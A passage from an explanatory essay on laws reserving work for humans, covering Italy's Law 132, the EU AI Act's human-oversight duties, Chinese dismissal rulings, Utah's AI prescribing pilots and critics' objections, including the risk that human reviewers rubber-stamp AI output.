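Italy's Law 132 covers far more jobs, but its rule is vaguer. Article 13, as printed in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), allows AI in the "intellectual professions" only for instrumental and supporting activities, and requires the professional's own intellectual work to predominate. Examples include lawyers, doctors, engineers and architects, and many such professionals must register with a professional body, according to the employment-law site kliemt.blog (2025).

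Nobody can easily tell when human work predominates. An architect might spend two hours on a design that software drafted in two minutes. Her work predominates if measured by time, but not by the number of lines drawn. Article 13 sets no fine. Another article provides that the law adds no duties for AI systems beyond those in the EU's AI Act, so the burden falls on the professional rather than on the company that sells the software.

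The Italian government proposed the law. MediaLaws' *Trust at the core* explains that the usual justification for Article 13 is the client's trust in the professional. Evidence that the professions obtained Article 13 is mostly circumstantial, but they clearly have influence. In August 2026 the Senate passed a bill to define which activities are reserved for each profession, and sent it to the lower house (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ddl professioni*). Marina Calderone, one of the two ministers behind the bill, led the national body of employment consultants before joining the government.

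Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI by striking for 148 days in 2023. Their contract protected their pay and credit by providing that AI is not a writer and that its output doesn't count as source material. A studio therefore couldn't generate a draft and pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Writers could use AI if the company agreed, but studios couldn't require them to. Studios also had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI.

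### Requiring a person to decide or review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

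These articles don't require a person to make each decision. One trained employee could supervise software that rejects thousands of job applications a day, although EU data protection law separately gives people some rights to human review of fully automated decisions. The oversight duty is not yet in force for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

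When courts use AI, Italy's Law 132 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting the law, weighing the evidence and issuing a ruling. The law also leaves treatment decisions to doctors and makes a human official solely responsible for administrative decisions made with the help of AI.

California nearly adopted a similar rule for employers. Senate Bill 7, backed by the state's labour federation, would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone and required a person to review such decisions. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling its restrictions too broad. The bill fitted public opinion well, since fewer than one in ten of Rutgers' respondents would let AI make the final hiring decision. Its problem was that it would have imposed a duty on employers throughout the state, who had their own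 lobbyists.

### Dismissed by AI, or because of it

Several rules protect workers from being dismissed by AI. Under an Italian draft decree of July 2026 on couriers and other platform workers, only a human could suspend a worker, end the contract or close the account, and a decision made any other way would be void (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*). Workers would also get a written explanation of automated decisions within 15 days of asking. An EU directive required member states to adopt such rules by December 2, 2026. NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l'algoritmo* later described the same principle.

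A separate Italian decree, in force since October 23, 2026, voids sanctions based on the unlawful use of AI and lets employees ask how much AI influenced a decision about them (NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI*).

None of this stops a human manager from dismissing a courier because a delivery robot is cheaper. Few laws address this threat, which is the one most people have in mind when they tell pollsters that AI will take jobs.

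The best-known rulings on replacing workers with AI come from China. A Beijing company employed a man surnamed Liu to collect map data by hand, then switched to automated collection, closed his department and dismissed him. Chinese law allows dismissal when the "objective circumstances" behind a contract change so much that the parties can't carry it out, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators disagreed because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, not an outside event like a natural disaster. Beijing's labour authorities published the case as guidance in December 2025, and a court in Hangzhou reached a similar conclusion in 2026.

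These rulings make replacing workers more expensive but don't forbid it. A company can still automate a task if it retrains the worker, finds him reasonable alternative work or pays compensation. Individual workers brought the cases under a general labour law written before modern AI, so a protection can exist without a campaign for it.

### Making companies disclose

Disclosure rules place the lightest requirements on companies. In Italy, professionals have to tell clients in clear and simple language which AI systems they use, and employers have to inform their workers about AI use. Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has included a question about whether AI or other automation contributed. In roughly the first year, about 160 companies filed the form and none answered yes.

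That result is hard to believe if AI is causing layoffs, but a company can often truthfully avoid calling them AI layoffs. If it stops hiring for two years and then cuts staff when sales fall, the layoffs have several causes. It also has reason not to volunteer a cause that would embarrass it. The 76% who told the Institute for Family Studies that employers should have to report AI layoffs might learn little from such a law unless it defined which layoffs count and gave someone the power to check the reports.

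### Why small groups get specific protection

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones. Suppose a ban on AI therapy saves each of 10,000 therapists $5,000 a year and costs each of 12.5 million residents $4. Both totals are $50 million. But a therapist has good reason to pay dues to an association that lobbies for the ban, while no resident will travel to the state capital to save $4. Each resident would also benefit from others' lobbying against the ban without doing any.

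The same problem affects people who want work protected in general. A poll of 2,511 working-class registered voters for Working Families Power, a left-wing campaign group, shows how broad their demands are. In the poll, 73% were concerned about AI causing job losses in the country and 62% about the effect on themselves or people close to them. According to The New Republic, the poll classified voters as working class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and whether they had savings to fall back on.

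Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports 84% support for free training for displaced workers and 79% for rules making companies share AI's gains through better pay or shorter hours. The least popular policy, a tax on large companies that replace workers with AI, had 69% support. Respondents also wanted companies to give notice before replacing jobs. Some of the wording was leading, such as a statement that contrasted "working people" with billionaires getting richer.

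None of the reported policies would reserve a job for a human. After the midterms, two organisers from the campaign group Make the Road Action asked for similar policies in In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, including a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies. A broad movement has members in hundreds of occupations, so it has little reason to fight for any one of them. It asks for money, training and a say, which a trucker and a filing clerk can both use. These measures are expensive or affect most large companies, so they have powerful opponents.

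A professional association can ask for something much smaller. It knows which tasks its members do and can help draft the exceptions, and a regulator already licenses them. Illinois already barred unlicensed people from practising therapy, so it only had to extend that rule to software. A union can also strike, so the screenwriters didn't need a legislature.

Organised groups can still lose. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a human driver in heavy autonomous trucks, with strong support from the Teamsters union, and Newsom vetoed both. The social workers had weaker opponents and a more persuasive case, since lawmakers had just read about chatbots giving dangerous advice. They probably also benefited from public opinion, because a group that wants a rule most people find reasonable has less to fear from publicity, even if few of those people would campaign for it.

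### Do the protected jobs match public opinion?

Laws that reserve therapy for humans closely match public opinion. Marriage and family therapists ranked near the top of Friis and Riley's list of jobs considered off-limits to AI, as did administrative law judges. Italy's law reserves judges' work for humans.

Clergy and childcare workers ranked even higher, but no AI law described here protects them, and the Illinois Act exempts religious counselling. American courts would probably strike down a law on who may preach, so congregations will have to decide that. Childcare rules in many places already require a minimum number of adults per child, although these rules weren't written to address robots.

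Weak organisation could explain why childcare workers have no specific protection, since they are poorly paid and often work in small nurseries or private homes. They also face little competition from machines so far, because no robot can look after a roomful of toddlers, whereas companies already sell therapy chatbots to the public. If capable robots arrive and the law stays the same, weak organisation will be the better explanation.

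Italy's law also covers work that the public would readily automate. Transportation planners, for example, were near the bottom of Friis and Riley's list. In Italy, registered engineers and planners do this kind of work, so Article 13 limits AI to supporting them. Italians may feel differently from Americans, but nobody seems to have asked them about this job. The law protects a legal category that existed long before AI, and it doesn't distinguish between doctors and planners by how people feel about machines doing their work.

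American dockworkers are another likely mismatch between job protection and public opinion. Because a strike can close the ports, their union won a 2025 contract that keeps fully automated equipment out of East and Gulf Coast ports until 2030. But Friis and Riley's respondents accepted the automation of conveyor operators, whose work is broadly similar, and few people object morally to a machine lifting a container.

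The working-class voters in the Working Families Power poll expected AI to hurt truckers, retail workers, office workers and creative workers. Of these groups, only some creative workers have protection comparable to the Illinois therapists', and they got it through a union contract. Rules that reserve work for people have so far mostly protected workers with a licence or a strong union, and many of the workers the public worries about have neither.

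### Utah lets AI prescribe

Utah, by contrast, lets its AI office waive existing rules so that a company can test a product under supervision. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone.

On October 5, a second pilot went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

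The staged review can expose a bad system but can't rule out rare errors. If the AI made a serious mistake in one prescription out of 50, the chance of finding none in the first 100 would be about 13% (0.98<sup>100</sup>), so the physician would probably catch the problem. If it made one in 1,000, the chance of finding none in the first 500 would be about 61% (0.999<sup>500</sup>), even if the physician never missed an error. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be a weaker basis for letting AI prescribe drugs that can kill.

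Utah treats objections to AI prescribing as concerns about performance, so the human role can shrink as evidence accumulates. The Illinois Act, by contrast, sets no performance standard that would let an AI qualify as a therapist. Utah's case also shows that a company and a willing state agency can change who does a job without broad public demand. In 2026, a majority of Americans still said that AI was worse than people at giving medical advice, but few outside medicine had reason to keep track of a waiver for acne treatment.

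### What critics say about human-only rules

The most common objection to reserving work for humans is that it raises costs. If only a lawyer may do work that software does for a few dollars, clients have to pay for a lawyer, and some will go without. Similarly, a person who can't afford a therapist may be worse off if the state also forbids the cheaper alternative. Experts who testified in Illinois rejected the idea that AI is a cheaper substitute for expert care, but their argument holds only if AI provides worse care.

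Lawmakers could instead try to pass the savings from AI on to clients. Italy's October decree requires the official parameters for professional fees to be revised within a year to take account of AI, according to professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (2026). Courts use such parameters to settle fees, and public bodies use them to set prices in tenders for architecture and engineering. Some clients will pay less, with a human still responsible, if the new parameters reflect the time AI saves; otherwise, professionals can keep the difference.

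A related objection is that people get worse service once AI outperforms the protected worker. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) describes a test on tasks from 44 occupations in which expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a human professional's 83% of the time. AI has improved since. Defenders of human-only rules can answer that professionals must do more than produce documents, such as noticing when a client has asked for the wrong thing and taking the blame for bad advice. This answer is persuasive for judges and therapists but less so for routine drafting. Legislators could deal with the uncertainty by having such a law expire after a few years unless they review new evidence and renew it.

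Critics also say that these laws protect incumbents, and the regulator's own account of the Illinois law partly supports this. Protecting jobs is a defensible motive, since about eight in ten Americans want the government to make protecting workers a priority. The more serious problem is that the laws don't protect all workers equally. A rule that makes a lawyer responsible for the work protects the partner who signs it, but not the junior staff who used to prepare it. Tawil cites Stanford economists who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If firms stop training juniors, they will eventually run out of people qualified to supervise the software.

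A requirement to have a human involved may preserve very few jobs. Tawil gives the example of a shop that keeps human oversight but cuts three jobs by replacing four cashiers with four self-checkout machines and one employee to watch them.

The particular objection to human review is that reviewers may approve whatever the AI produces. Checking is dull, the software is usually right, and an employer who bought it to save time will want them to work quickly. Careless approval is also hard to detect, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same approval rate. If an AI is right in 99% of cases, a reviewer who approves everything will agree with it 100% of the time, and one who catches every mistake will agree 99% of the time.

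Employers or regulators could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by inserting cases with known errors, as airports do when they add fake weapons to screeners' X-ray images. They could also limit how many files each reviewer handles, or have reviewers record their own judgement on some cases before seeing the AI's. These measures take time and reduce the savings from automation. The EU's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority allows for such measures but doesn't prescribe them, so the quality of review will depend heavily on who enforces the law.
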